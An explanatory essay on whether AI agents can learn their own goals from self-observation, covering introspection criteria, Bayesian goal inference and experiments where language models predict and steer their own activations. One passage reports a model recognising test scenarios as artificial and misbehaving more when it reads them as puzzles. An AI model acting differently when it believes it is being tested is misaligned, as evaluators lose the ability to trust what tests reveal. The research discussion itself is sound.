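# What an AI Agent Can Learn About Its Own Goals by Observing Itself

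## What it means for an agent to learn its goals by observing itself

An AI agent is a program that acts, observes the results and uses them to decide what to do next. Most of today's agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that generates text one fragment at a time. Ordinary code around the model assembles its instructions, runs the tools it calls and feeds the results back in. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. This process produces a record of messages, tool calls and results, which the agent can read. The agent can also answer questions about itself, fluently and in the first person. Such an answer is called a self-report, whether or not it is true. How much a self-report reveals about the agent's goals depends on what the report is based on.

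Suppose a travel company's assistant keeps bringing up trains. When a user asks for a hotel in Lyon, it suggests one beside the station and includes a train timetable. When another user asks about flight delays, it gives them a comparison of night trains. After some weeks, someone at the company asks the assistant what it is trying to do, and it replies that it wants to help travellers cut their emissions.

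The assistant could base that reply on the record, meaning its past messages and their context, including the company's instructions. If the transcripts show it promoting trains even on routes where the coach is cleaner, the emissions explanation looks weak. It could also base the reply on its internal state at that moment, or on general knowledge. The model's training text contained a great deal about chatbots and about people who like trains, and such people tend to give emissions as their reason. An answer from general knowledge may well be right, but it would have been the same whatever the assistant was really doing.

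The company can get the record and general knowledge without the assistant, so it could give the transcripts to a different model and ask it the same question. This comparison is an outside-observer control. If the other model does as well, the assistant's own answer adds nothing to the transcripts. A system has privileged access when it can learn something about itself better or more easily than an outside observer with the same public evidence could. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use hunger as an example. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while everyone else has to rely on your face, your words or a measurement.

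### Goals, planners and habits

A goal is an outcome that a system's choices work together to bring about. The word has a behavioural sense and a stronger one. In the behavioural sense, the assistant has train bookings as its goal if it keeps adjusting its choices to produce them. For example, it quotes prices to thrifty users and scenery to the rest, and it gives out a phone number when the booking page breaks. Anyone can check this from outside. In the stronger sense, a pattern inside the system must represent the outcome "the user books a train", and the process that picks the next action must use that pattern. A seedling that bends round an obstacle towards the light has a goal in the behavioural sense without any such pattern.

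A planner is a system that chooses actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. A habit is a fixed link from situation to action that does not depend on predicted outcomes. Suppose the railway staff go on strike and the news is in the assistant's context. If the assistant is a planner aiming at train bookings, it has no reason to bring up trains that day, because none of the conversations it can predict ends in a booking. If it runs on habit, it still gives the timetable when a user mentions a trip. The basic difficulty with learning about goals from a record is that the planner and the habit can produce identical transcripts on every ordinary day.

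A system's self-model is the part of its knowledge that represents the system itself and predicts what it will do. The assistant's self-model could represent it as a planner with environmental motives when it is in fact a collection of habits. Its reply about emissions would then be a confabulation, a plausible account of its own reasons that does not come from the actual reasons. Researchers can test a self-model by asking the system for self-predictions, which are forecasts of its own later behaviour. They can also plant a behaviour by fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples), so that they know the right answer before they ask.

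### What a language model can read of its own work

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text so far, it computes a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. These numbers are called activations, and they make up the model's internal state. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's list to score every token that might come next. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The model can draw on its earlier work in two ways. It processes the tokens it has already produced, just as it processes those a user typed. Through a mechanism called attention, each layer can also use information from the activations that lower layers computed at earlier tokens. The model may therefore still have access to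 something it computed three sentences ago, even if no word recorded it.

A second copy of the same model can share this inside view. In ordinary use, the activations follow entirely from the text and the model's fixed internal settings, so a copy given the same transcript computes the same activations. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that any model given another model's conversation history would continue as if it had been the speaker all along. They liken each turn of a conversation to a new instance of the model starting up with the history as input. An outsider who lacks the inside view is therefore either someone who has the transcript but not the model, or a different model.

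### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a self-report must meet. The first is accuracy, which models often fail, for instance when they claim knowledge they do not have. The second is grounding, which means that the description must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it learned the phrase in training and need not have inspected itself to produce it.

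Internality is the condition most relevant to the railway assistant. It requires the state to influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has produced. In Lindsey's example, experimenters steer a model into an obsession with some concept, and the model recognises the obsession after reading a few sentences of its own output. Its report is accurate and depends on the state, but it fails the internality condition because the model inferred the obsession from the text, as any reader could have.

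The last condition is metacognitive representation, which means that the model must register a fact about its own state before or while reporting it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the neurons that push a model towards the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins its answer with "I am thinking about" and then says "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is true, but the model never recognised anything about itself. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments do not demonstrate metacognitive representations directly. They use concept injection, which adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's activations while it works on something unrelated. The model then has to say whether it notices anything unusual, and making it more likely to say the concept's word is not enough by itself to produce an answer to that question.

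In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), other researchers go through the four conditions one by one to justify their test. The fourth condition remains the hardest to establish. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect tampering reliably, by a direct causal route, but nobody would say that it monitors itself.

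Accuracy, grounding and internality together give a usable definition of introspection as a self-report that is accurate because it depends, inside the system, on the state it describes. Much of what people would naturally call an agent observing itself does not meet this definition. If the assistant rereads its transcripts and concludes that it pushes trains, it has made an inference from a public record. The inference may be correct, and Lindsey grants that the ability is useful in practice, but the company could have worked out the same thing alone.

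### The temperature dispute

Researchers have argued over whether that sort of inference counts as introspection, mainly by discussing a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the sampling procedure draws the next token. The procedure divides each token's score by the temperature *T* before converting the scores into probabilities, so a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one comes up about 98 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 79 per cent of the time at 1.5. The procedure applies the temperature after the model's last layer, so none of the model's activations record the setting, and the model's only evidence of it is the text that came out.

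Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its own temperature. When asked directly, it mostly denied having one, and in some runs it took the question to be about body heat. It did better when they told it to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge the temperature from that. At 0.5, it wrote a plain zoological fact and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. The model does not always answer correctly, and they offer these examples as illustrations without measuring its accuracy.

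Comșa and Shanahan count the correct answers as a minimal kind of introspection. On their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state through a causal process linking the state to the report. Here, the temperature shapes the style, the model reasons about the style, and that reasoning produces the answer. The definition excludes some other self-reports. A later Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. It had no way to do that, and Comșa and Shanahan attribute the whole account to mimicry of how human writers talk.

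Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that the definition is too broad. For example, if an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer, he can correctly report that he has a fever. The fever caused his report, by way of the thermometer, but he has not introspected. They propose that introspection is a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than a third party could obtain it with the same amount of computation or less.

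They also ran the temperature test on four newer models from OpenAI and Google. First they asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or one with no adjective, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Then they compared a model judging its own sentence just after writing it, the same model judging the sentence when it was presented as somebody's text, and a different model judging it. The model judging its own sentence just after writing it had no advantage over the other two.

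None of the guesses, including the outsider's, beat chance. Reports at chance level fail the accuracy clause of Comșa and Shanahan's definition too, so the experiment separates the two definitions less clearly than the thermometer example does. It is also not an exact repeat of the original, because the older Gemini models were no longer available, including Gemini Pro 1.0, which Comșa and Shanahan had picked because its output varied more with temperature.

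A model could infer its own sampling temperature better than an outsider. The scores it gave to candidate tokens leave traces in its activations, and it could in principle compare them with the tokens that the sampling procedure drew. A run of unlikely draws would point to a high temperature. A different model, reading only the text, does not have those scores. The results give no evidence that the four models made this comparison.

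One argument for the lighter definition comes from how people may know themselves. Comșa and Shanahan note that, on one respectable family of theories, humans know their own minds by applying to themselves the reasoning they use on others. A definition that requires special access could then exclude humans too. The lighter definition also requires a causal chain that one can inspect. Song and colleagues reply that the practical reason to want introspection from an AI is that it might tell us what an external evaluator cannot. They concede that a model with a shortcut to the value of a single neuron that takes little compute would meet their own definition, though hardly anyone would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues think privileged access is necessary but insufficient, because every computation in a language model runs on its hidden activations, including computations that aren't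 introspective, such as classifying a film review as positive.

For the travel company, much of this dispute is about how to use a word. An inference from transcripts is enough if the company only wants an accurate account of what the assistant is doing, and it hardly matters who makes the inference. But if the company is deciding whether the assistant's testimony adds any evidence beyond the transcripts, Song and colleagues have the right test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

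### The human precedent

Psychologists had a version of this argument half a century ago. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, they cut a passage from an extract of a novel and found no detectable difference in the extract's emotional impact. Most readers of the full version said the passage had added to the impact, and readers of the cut version, shown the passage afterwards, predicted almost exactly the same effect, as one would expect if both groups were relying on common theories about what moves people. Nisbett and Wilson held that even correct reports of this sort come from such theories happening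 to be right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) replies that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they know the process of deciding. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an outsider would, but only to the extent that their internal cues are weak or ambiguous, in a formulation that Greenwald (1975) quotes. Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions, under conditions that made the writing feel like a free choice. The writers' opinions moved towards the essays, and when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported the new opinion as the one they had held all along.

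## A worked example: a small agent that watches itself choose

Anyone who infers their own attitudes from behaviour has to know which behaviour is theirs. *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"* (Gold and Scassellati, 2007) describes a robot called Nico that learned to do this by watching things move. Nico was a humanoid upper body with the arm and head movements of a one-year-old child. It sorted the objects in front of its camera into itself, other animate beings and inanimate things.

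Feedback from Nico's motors showed whether they were running, and its camera showed, about nine times a second, whether each object in view was moving. The robot compared three models of every object. In the inanimate model, motion is rare noise. In the self model, the chance of seeing motion depends on whether the robot's motors are running. The model of another person is a copy of the self model with the motor state hidden, so the robot has to infer from the motion when that person is acting. At each new observation, Nico multiplied each model's score by the probability of that observation under the model.

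All the probabilities started at 0.5, a poor guess. Nico then watched its arm for four minutes while moving it to a random position every five seconds or so. Students walked past in the corridor, and nobody told the robot which object was the arm. By the end, it estimated the chance of seeing the arm move at 0.73 when its motors ran and 0.11 when they did not, compared with 0.02 for an inanimate object. Nico's starting odds were 8 to 1 that an object was inanimate rather than itself. A single frame in which the motors run and the object moves multiplies the odds of "self" by 0.73/0.02, or 36.5, which makes them about 4.6 to 1 in favour. A person is harder to rule out because people move too, but the robot can tell them from itself by whether their movements start and stop with its motors.

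Nico classed its reflection in a mirror as itself after one full sweep of its arm. It classed Gold as another animate being while he checked his watch, drank water and juggled. The two researchers repeated the experiment 20 times, and the robot classed both correctly every time. Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot* quotes Scassellati calling the method "this dumb simple algorithm". He and Gold point out that Nico did not take the full mirror test, in which an animal has to use its reflection to find a mark on its own body.

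Nico's verdict depends on its real motor state, so it is grounded in the sense that section 1 took from Lindsey. An observer connected to the motors could do the same calculation, but one without that connection would have to rely on other clues. *Self Detection In Robots* cites an account of infancy based on the same idea, in which a child's first sense of being a separate subject comes from the regular pairing of its actions with their outcomes. But Nico learns only which arm it moves, not what the movements are for, and its movements were random.

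### A coin, an exit and three hypotheses

An agent can apply the same arithmetic to its goals. Imagine a program that moves around a small room containing a coin and an exit. The program and its numbers are invented to keep the sums easy. It can read the record of its past moves and one internal signal, which is a number. It does not know what it is aiming at, and it considers three hypotheses. Under A, it aims at the coin; under B, it aims at the exit; and under C, it has a habit of going right, whatever is there.

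To weigh them, it uses Bayes' rule:

P(h | data) ∝ P(h) × ∏ P(action | h) × ∏ P(internal signal | h)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis h before any data, and it is 1/3 for each of the three hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the agent multiplies the prior by the probability of each action and each signal reading under h. It then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to one.

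In the first ten episodes, the coin and the exit are both on the right, and the agent goes right every time. If each hypothesis gives that move a probability of 0.9, to allow for occasional mistakes, then ten such moves multiply the probability of each hypothesis by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. This factor is the same for all three hypotheses, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized, and each stays at 1/3. More episodes of the same kind would not change this.

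The agent also read its internal signal in four of those episodes, and each time the signal rose as the coin came nearer. Suppose the chance of that is 0.8 per episode under A. Under B and C it is 0.4, since an agent that doesn't want coins may still react to a bright object. The four readings together favour A over each alternative by a factor of (0.8/0.4)⁴, or 16, which raises the probability of A to 16/18, or 0.89. An outside observer who sees the moves but not the signal still gives A a probability of 1/3, so here the agent has privileged access.

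The figure of 0.89 depends on two things the agent did not observe. It needed the probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, which describe how such a signal behaves in different kinds of agent, and it could not learn these from its own history, which covers only one agent. It also assumed that the four readings were independent. If a detector had jammed in the "coin" position, the four readings would count as only one, the factor would be 2 instead of 16, and the probability of A would be only 0.5.

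Now the agent considers another possibility, B′, under which it aims at the exit but also has a good coin detector. Under B′, the signal tracks the coin with probability 0.8, as it does under A. With the same prior as the others, B′ also gets a weight of 16, and the probability of A falls to 16/34, or 0.47, although nothing in the room has changed. The agent had treated good evidence that it detects coins as evidence that it pursues them.

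In the next episode, the coin is on the left and the exit is still on the right. The agent goes left, which has probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under each of the other hypotheses. A's weight becomes 14.4 out of a total of 16.2, so its probability returns to 0.89. The outside observer, who has the same four hypotheses but sees only the moves, now gives A a probability of 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. A second such episode would raise the observer's probability to 0.96 and the agent's to 0.99. The internal signal gave the agent an early lead, but a couple of well-chosen episodes let the observer nearly catch up.

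A reflex towards coins would explain the agent's behaviour so far as well as A does. An agent with this reflex moves towards any coin it sees without predicting anything. This is a habit in the sense of section 1, though it looks like a goal from outside. If the reflex has the same prior as A, it takes half of A's probability, and A drops to 0.47 again. To tell them apart, the next episode puts a wall between the agent and a coin on the left. The reflex would press the agent against the wall, while a planner that wants the coin would go up and around, moving away from the coin for a few steps. The agent makes the detour, which has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under each of the other hypotheses, so A is now nine times as probable as the reflex.

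| Hypothesis | Ten runs to the right | Signal read four times | B′ added | Coin on the left | Reflex added | Detour round the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: aims at the coin | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| B: aims at the exit | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| C: always goes right | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| B′: aims at the exit, detects coins | – | – | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
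| Reflex towards coins | – | – | – | – | 0.47 | 0.10 |

### Correlation and intervention

An observation helps distinguish two hypotheses only to the extent that its probability differs under each. Ten runs to the right had the same probability under every hypothesis, so they didn't help, while a single run to the left favored some hypotheses over others by a factor of nine. That run didn't separate A from the reflex, because both predicted it. An agent has to think of a rival hypothesis before it can look for a situation that would test it against the others. The 0.89 in the last column is a probability among five hypotheses, and adding a sixth could halve it again.

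As long as the coin and the exit were both on the right, the agent's movement correlated perfectly with both. An agent that only reads its record has to wait until they happen to be in different places. An experimenter can move the coin, and so could the agent if it had the means. Another option is to intervene inside the agent. Suppose someone silences the coin signal while the coin and the exit are both on the right. Under A, the agent can no longer locate what it wants, so it goes right only, say, half the time. Under B′, it never used the signal to choose, so it still goes right with probability 0.9. If it goes right, the odds favoring B′ over A rise by a factor of 9/5, even though the room looks the same as before.

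The same problem arises when an agent tries to learn its own effects on the world. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, discuss an earlier walking robot that learned on flat ground to predict the results of its own movements. Its predictions absorbed the pull of gravity, because gravity was present every time it moved, and they expect that the robot would fail to stay upright on Mars. Their remedy is to let the agent compare each action with doing nothing:

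δ(a) = E[X′(a)] − E[X′(∅)]

X′(a) is what the agent observes after action a, ∅ is the null action, E is the average, and δ(a) is the average effect due to the agent. The paper's example is an agent trying to move into a neighbouring space that is free with probability *p*. The attempt moves it by *p* on average. If the agent looks at the space first, the effect is 1 when the space is free and 0 when it is not. The method assumes that everything else in the world would have happened in the same way whether the agent took action a or the null action. It also needs someone to decide in advance what counts as doing nothing.

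If the agent in the room occasionally stood still, it could establish that it reaches the coin only because it moves. It would learn the same about the exit. So each of an agent's effects is a candidate for its goal, and in ordinary conditions there may be many candidates.

### Why behaviour underdetermines goals

The coin example had a short list of hypotheses. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied what happens when the list is open. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as it can, where a reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward function from the policy. Ng and Russell (2000) found in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a large set of reward functions fits the same observed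 behaviour. With the coin and exit both on the right, going right is optimal for an agent rewarded for reaching the coin, the exit, any mixture of the two, or the right-hand wall. It is also optimal if every reward is zero, because then all policies are equally good.

Ng and Russell choose among these with rules of thumb, such as preferring a reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes another, an adjustable penalty that favours solutions with rewards in only a few states. These preferences are reasonable, but they serve the same function as the priors in the coin example and do not come from the data.

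Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, grant that an observer could resolve much of this ambiguity by watching a perfectly rational agent in a wide enough class of environments. The ambiguity that remains is harmless, such as whether the coin is worth one point or ten. Then they drop the assumption of rationality. People forget things, plan badly and are swayed by irrelevant numbers, so their behaviour depends on two unknowns, a reward function *R* and a planning method *p*. Here *p* can be any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, however foolish. (They call this a planner, which is a broader use of the word than a system that compares predicted outcomes.) The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*).

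Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planning method produces π from that reward function. To prove it, let *p* be the method that ignores the reward function and always produces π. They also give the observer perfect knowledge of the policy, including what the agent would do in every possible situation. The observer therefore learns nothing new by moving the coin or building a wall.

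They then build some odd pairs that fit any policy whatever:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planning method produces π regardless. In the room, this agent wants nothing and has a habit for every layout.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action the agent in fact takes and 0 for any other, and the method takes the best immediate reward. This agent is perfectly rational, and its one desire is to do exactly what it does.
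- The agent loses a point for each thing it does, and its method always picks the worst option.

The most troubling pair negates both the method and the reward function of a sensible explanation. The method −*p* treats a reward function the way *p* treats its negative, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. If the agent in the room loves coins and is good at getting them, its moves are equally consistent with hating coins and being so bad at avoiding them that it walks round walls to reach one. If the coin-hating hypothesis gets the same prior as A in the table, the probability of A drops from 0.89 to 0.47 again. This time no further episode can restore it, because the two hypotheses give every move the same probability.

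Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the coin-hater, silly as it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann use the standard formal measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. By this measure, the coin-hater is only two minus signs longer than the coin-lover. The other odd pairs need little beyond the policy itself, and any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so they are close to the shortest possible. A sensible account of a human is probably longer, because it has to state how strong each bias is and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. For humans, then, simplicity may favour the wrong answer. The agent in the room has few biases to describe, so a sensible account of it is also short, and simplicity leaves the coin-lover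 and the coin-hater tied.

Parts of the argument fall short of proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that any reasonable language can express operations such as negation in a short program. They only conjecture that sensible accounts of humans are long, and their support for this is mostly qualitative. People also judge each other's aims every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions. The coin example also contains some, including the decision to leave the coin-hater off the list.

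Beliefs add another unknown. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) treat an agent as if it were maximising its chance of reaching a goal in the environment it believes itself to be in. They prove that every system has at least one such reading, though possibly a trivial one, and usually there are many. Even an agent that presses itself against the wall can be read as an ideal coin-seeker that believes walls are passable. The detour showed that the agent does not combine a reflex with good eyesight, but calling the reflex aimless assumes that an agent pursuing the coin would know what a wall is. McGregor and colleagues accept this consequence, and they regard a description in terms of goals and beliefs as an optional way of explaining behaviour that does not compete with a description of the mechanism.

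### What an agent gains from seeing its own algorithm

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the whole policy but nothing about the algorithm that produces it. An agent that could read its own algorithm would know more. Suppose the program in the room opens its code and finds a loop that predicts the result of each possible route, counts the coins in each result and takes the route with the highest count. This rules out the habit, the reflex and both exit hypotheses without running a single episode. The agent would also have a goal in the stronger sense of section 1, since it chooses its route by the predicted number of coins.

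A weaker form of the coin-hater reading is still possible, because the same loop can be described as finding the route with the lowest negative count. Calling the coin the goal requires the convention that a system wants whatever its search maximises, which is a modest normative assumption that few people would dispute. A bigger difficulty arises if the count is an unlabelled number that the agent learned to compute from images. If every coin so far has been yellow, the number may track yellowness instead of coins. The code would not settle which, so the agent would have to look at something yellow that isn't a coin, or a coin that isn't yellow. It would then be relying on correlations again, this time between what it sees and a number inside itself.

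An agent also has to recognise the code as its own. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave an agent built on Qwen3-4B tools for reading and writing files and ran it in the folder that held its own program. When they asked it to find the program modelling an agent and say what the user's next query would be, it found the file, read the stored list of queries and gave the right one. It answered correctly when they worded questions as being about the agent in the files, but failed when they asked about itself, apparently because it did not connect the code with the system reading it. These are informal observations of one small language model not trained for the task, and a larger one might do better. Citing later work by Gold and Scassellati, Nachkov and colleagues suggest that an agent could build a representation of itself as Nico did, by noticing what its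 own control signals affect and labelling it "I".

Even with that connection made, the code in the folder would have been the harness. A language model chooses using the billions of learned numbers in its network, and researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a model plans ahead at all.

Short of reading its algorithm, an agent can infer an internal state from a signal, as the agent in the room did with its coin signal. Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, built reinforcement-learning agents that do this. Each agent moves around a grid of seven squares by seven looking for food, which is worth one point per step. The agent calculates a "happiness" value from its rewards, and in some versions also from its expectations and comparisons. It then treats any negative value as a sign of a hidden state called pain, and Bayes' rule gives it a running probability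 that it is in pain. That probability feeds back into what the agent learns from:

well-being = happiness − *w* × P(pain | observations so far)

where *w* sets how much the pain counts. In the version that they call normal pain, a negative signal has a probability of 0.8 if the agent is in pain and 0.1 if it is not. The estimated probability of pain starts at about 0.22. One negative signal raises it to about 0.70, and one harmless signal lowers it to about 0.06.

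These agents generally did better than agents without the pain component. In the harder setting, the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps in a 5,000-step life. Among agents whose happiness came from food alone, the best one with normal pain averaged about 3,102 points, compared with about 1,587 for the best one without pain. Petrowski and Gašić conclude that an agent learns better when it models one of its own aversive states.

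Their third version weakens that conclusion. In "chronic pain", a negative signal has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain, so by Bayes' rule observing one can never change the estimate. The other settings keep the estimate at about 0.78 throughout, so the agent's belief about its own state doesn't depend on anything that happens to it. Yet this agent collected about 4,143 points, the most of the three. Petrowski and Gašić note that the chronic version approximates a constant deduction from happiness. Such a deduction can help by itself, presumably because it makes familiar squares less attractive and drives the agent to explore. The scores are therefore evidence that a penalty can improve learning in this world, but not that self-knowledge can.

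The normal version does have a belief that depends on the agent's internal signal. But an outside observer with the same signal and settings would calculate the same number, so the agent's only advantage is its access to the signal. It is also unclear what the belief could be right or wrong about, because the hidden pain state exists only as a variable in the model that the agent uses to infer it. The coin agent's question was better defined, because some part of that agent either did or did not choose routes by their coins.

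### Goals as events an agent expects to cause

If reward functions are hard to pin down, one might define goals without them. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an essay from the MATS research programme, tries this for systems that work by prediction. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the agent believes it. For example, "I grab that glass of water" is an action if believing it reliably leads the agent to grab the glass. The essay defines a goal as an event that the agent considers probable and that, in the agent's own model, depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal by this definition. "The sun will rise" is not, because it will happen whatever the agent does, and neither is "I will freeze", which depends on the agent's actions but is unlikely.

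Language models motivate the essay, which cites a finding by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognises a test scenario as artificial and sometimes behaves unethically anyway. The model avoids misbehaving when it interprets the scenario as a trap, but is more likely to misbehave when it interprets it as a puzzle or a simulation. The essay argues that an agent with fixed preferences over outcomes should want the same thing in each case, whereas a predictor continues whatever story it finds most coherent. The finding is consistent with the model being a predictor, but also with it having a stable desire to do what the tester expects.

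The definition suits an agent that observes itself, because the agent can apply it to its own forecasts. The agent must estimate how likely an event is and how likely it would be if the agent did nothing. Wilkins and Stathis's null action supplies the second estimate. If the agent in the room estimates a 0.9 probability that it will hold the coin by the end of the episode, and a probability of 0 if it stood still, the coin is a goal.

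Unwanted side effects pass the same test. Moving drains the agent's battery. The agent is nearly certain that this will happen and would expect much less drain if it stood still, so draining the battery is also a goal by this definition. An appendix to the essay separates actions from their consequences, so drinking water counts as an action and being hydrated counts as a consequence. But draining the battery and getting the coin are both consequences, and the appendix gives no way to tell which one the agent is pursuing. An experimenter could find out by offering the agent an equally short route that uses less power and seeing whether the agent takes it.

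The definition also wrongly excludes distant goals, as the essay acknowledges. Someone who sets out to win an Olympic medal doesn't think at the start that she will probably win one. A young athlete might put her chance of a medal at 1 in 10,000 and her chance of a training injury at 9 in 10, with no chance of either if she gave up the sport. The definition would then count the injury as her goal, but not the medal. Dropping the requirement that the event be probable, and counting anything her actions make more likely, would include the medal. But it would also include the injury, whose probability rises far more, and it would make freezing a goal of anyone who goes for a walk in the snow.

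The essay suggests treating a long-term goal as a bias in favour of one belief, held so firmly that other beliefs have to change to fit it. The athlete keeps believing "I will win a medal" and revises what she expects to eat and how she expects to spend her mornings. She doesn't hold her belief that she will get injured as firmly, and would happily revise it if someone showed her a safer way to train. This would solve both problems if there were a way to tell which beliefs stay fixed and which get revised, but the essay concedes that the mathematics for this is still missing. An agent could not tell from its ordinary forecasts. During the first ten episodes in the room, "I will hold the coin" and "I will be at the exit" are equally probable and depend equally on the agent moving. It finds out which one it gives up only when the coin is on the left.

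## Models that learn from labels made out of their own activations

A language model has no readout of its own activations, but researchers can give it one by borrowing neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience. In neurofeedback, a computer records a person's brain activity, reduces it to a single score and displays the score while the person tries to change it. Someone who is afraid of spiders might look at pictures of them and try to lower a fear score, using whatever mental trick seems to work.

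Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They used a model's activations to score a series of sentences, wrote the scores into its context and asked it to predict the next score. This directly tests whether an agent can learn from correlations between its context and its internal state.

### How the experimenters make the labels

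The experiment begins with a direction in activation space. At any one layer, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the study, computes 4,096 activations for each token. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a single number, which measures how far the activations lie along that direction. Ji-An and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens of a sentence and then calculate

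a = w · h̄, with label 1 if a > θ and label 0 otherwise

where h̄ is the averaged activations, w is the direction and θ is the median value of a, so that about half the sentences get each label.

They chose directions in two ways. One was to take sentences that people had already sorted, for example into acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and find the weights that best separated the two groups. The resulting direction has a meaning they could state in words. The other was to use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most from one sentence to the next, regardless of meaning. The first component accounts for the most variance, the second for the most of what remains, and so on. Most of these components had little to do with the morality direction, and it is hard to say what they stand for.

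The labelled sentences then go into the prompt. It tells the model that each label is "the score of the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence" and that it should try to work out how the score is calculated. The user's message is always "Say something", which gives no hint. The sentence appears in the assistant's reply with its label attached, as though the model had written both. Here is a miniature version with invented sentences and numbers, for a morality direction with a threshold of 0.4:

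| Sentence in the prompt | Activation along the direction (not in the prompt) | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| I gave my seat to a man on crutches. | 2.1 | 1 |
| I read my sister's diary while she was out. | −1.4 | 0 |
| I paid back the money I owed my neighbour. | 1.6 | 1 |
| I told the new cashier the wrong code as a joke. | −0.3 | 0 |
| I drove my grandmother to her appointment. | 1.9 | ? |

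The model has to fill in the last label, and the right answer is 1. The experimenters compare the scores it gives the tokens "1" and "0" there and count the higher-scoring token as its prediction.

In a second kind of task, the experimenters ask the model to imitate one of the labels and measure whether its activations move along the direction as requested. Under "explicit control", the model writes its own sentence. Under "implicit control", the experimenters supply the sentence, so the model can only change how it processes the words.

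### What the models could report and control

Ji-An and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Most of the sentences came from the ETHICS collection, which contains first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They used 600 sentences to find the directions and another 600 for the tests, and a prompt held up to 256 labelled examples. They repeated the experiments with true and false statements, happy and sad scenarios, and sycophantic and sincere remarks.

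Llama 3.1 8B predicted labels more accurately the more examples it had. It learned the morality direction fastest, and its accuracy there levelled off above its accuracy on any of the principal components. It did better on the early components, which account for more of the variance, than on the later ones. Its accuracy was always well below that of a simple classifier that Ji-An and colleagues trained on the activations themselves, which they call an ideal observer. The activations therefore contained enough information for near-perfect answers, but the model used only part of it when answering.

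The models also had some control over their activations, which they moved much further when they could write their own sentence than when the experimenters supplied one. The effects were generally larger in bigger models and at deeper layers. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it sometimes pushed the activations beyond their usual range.

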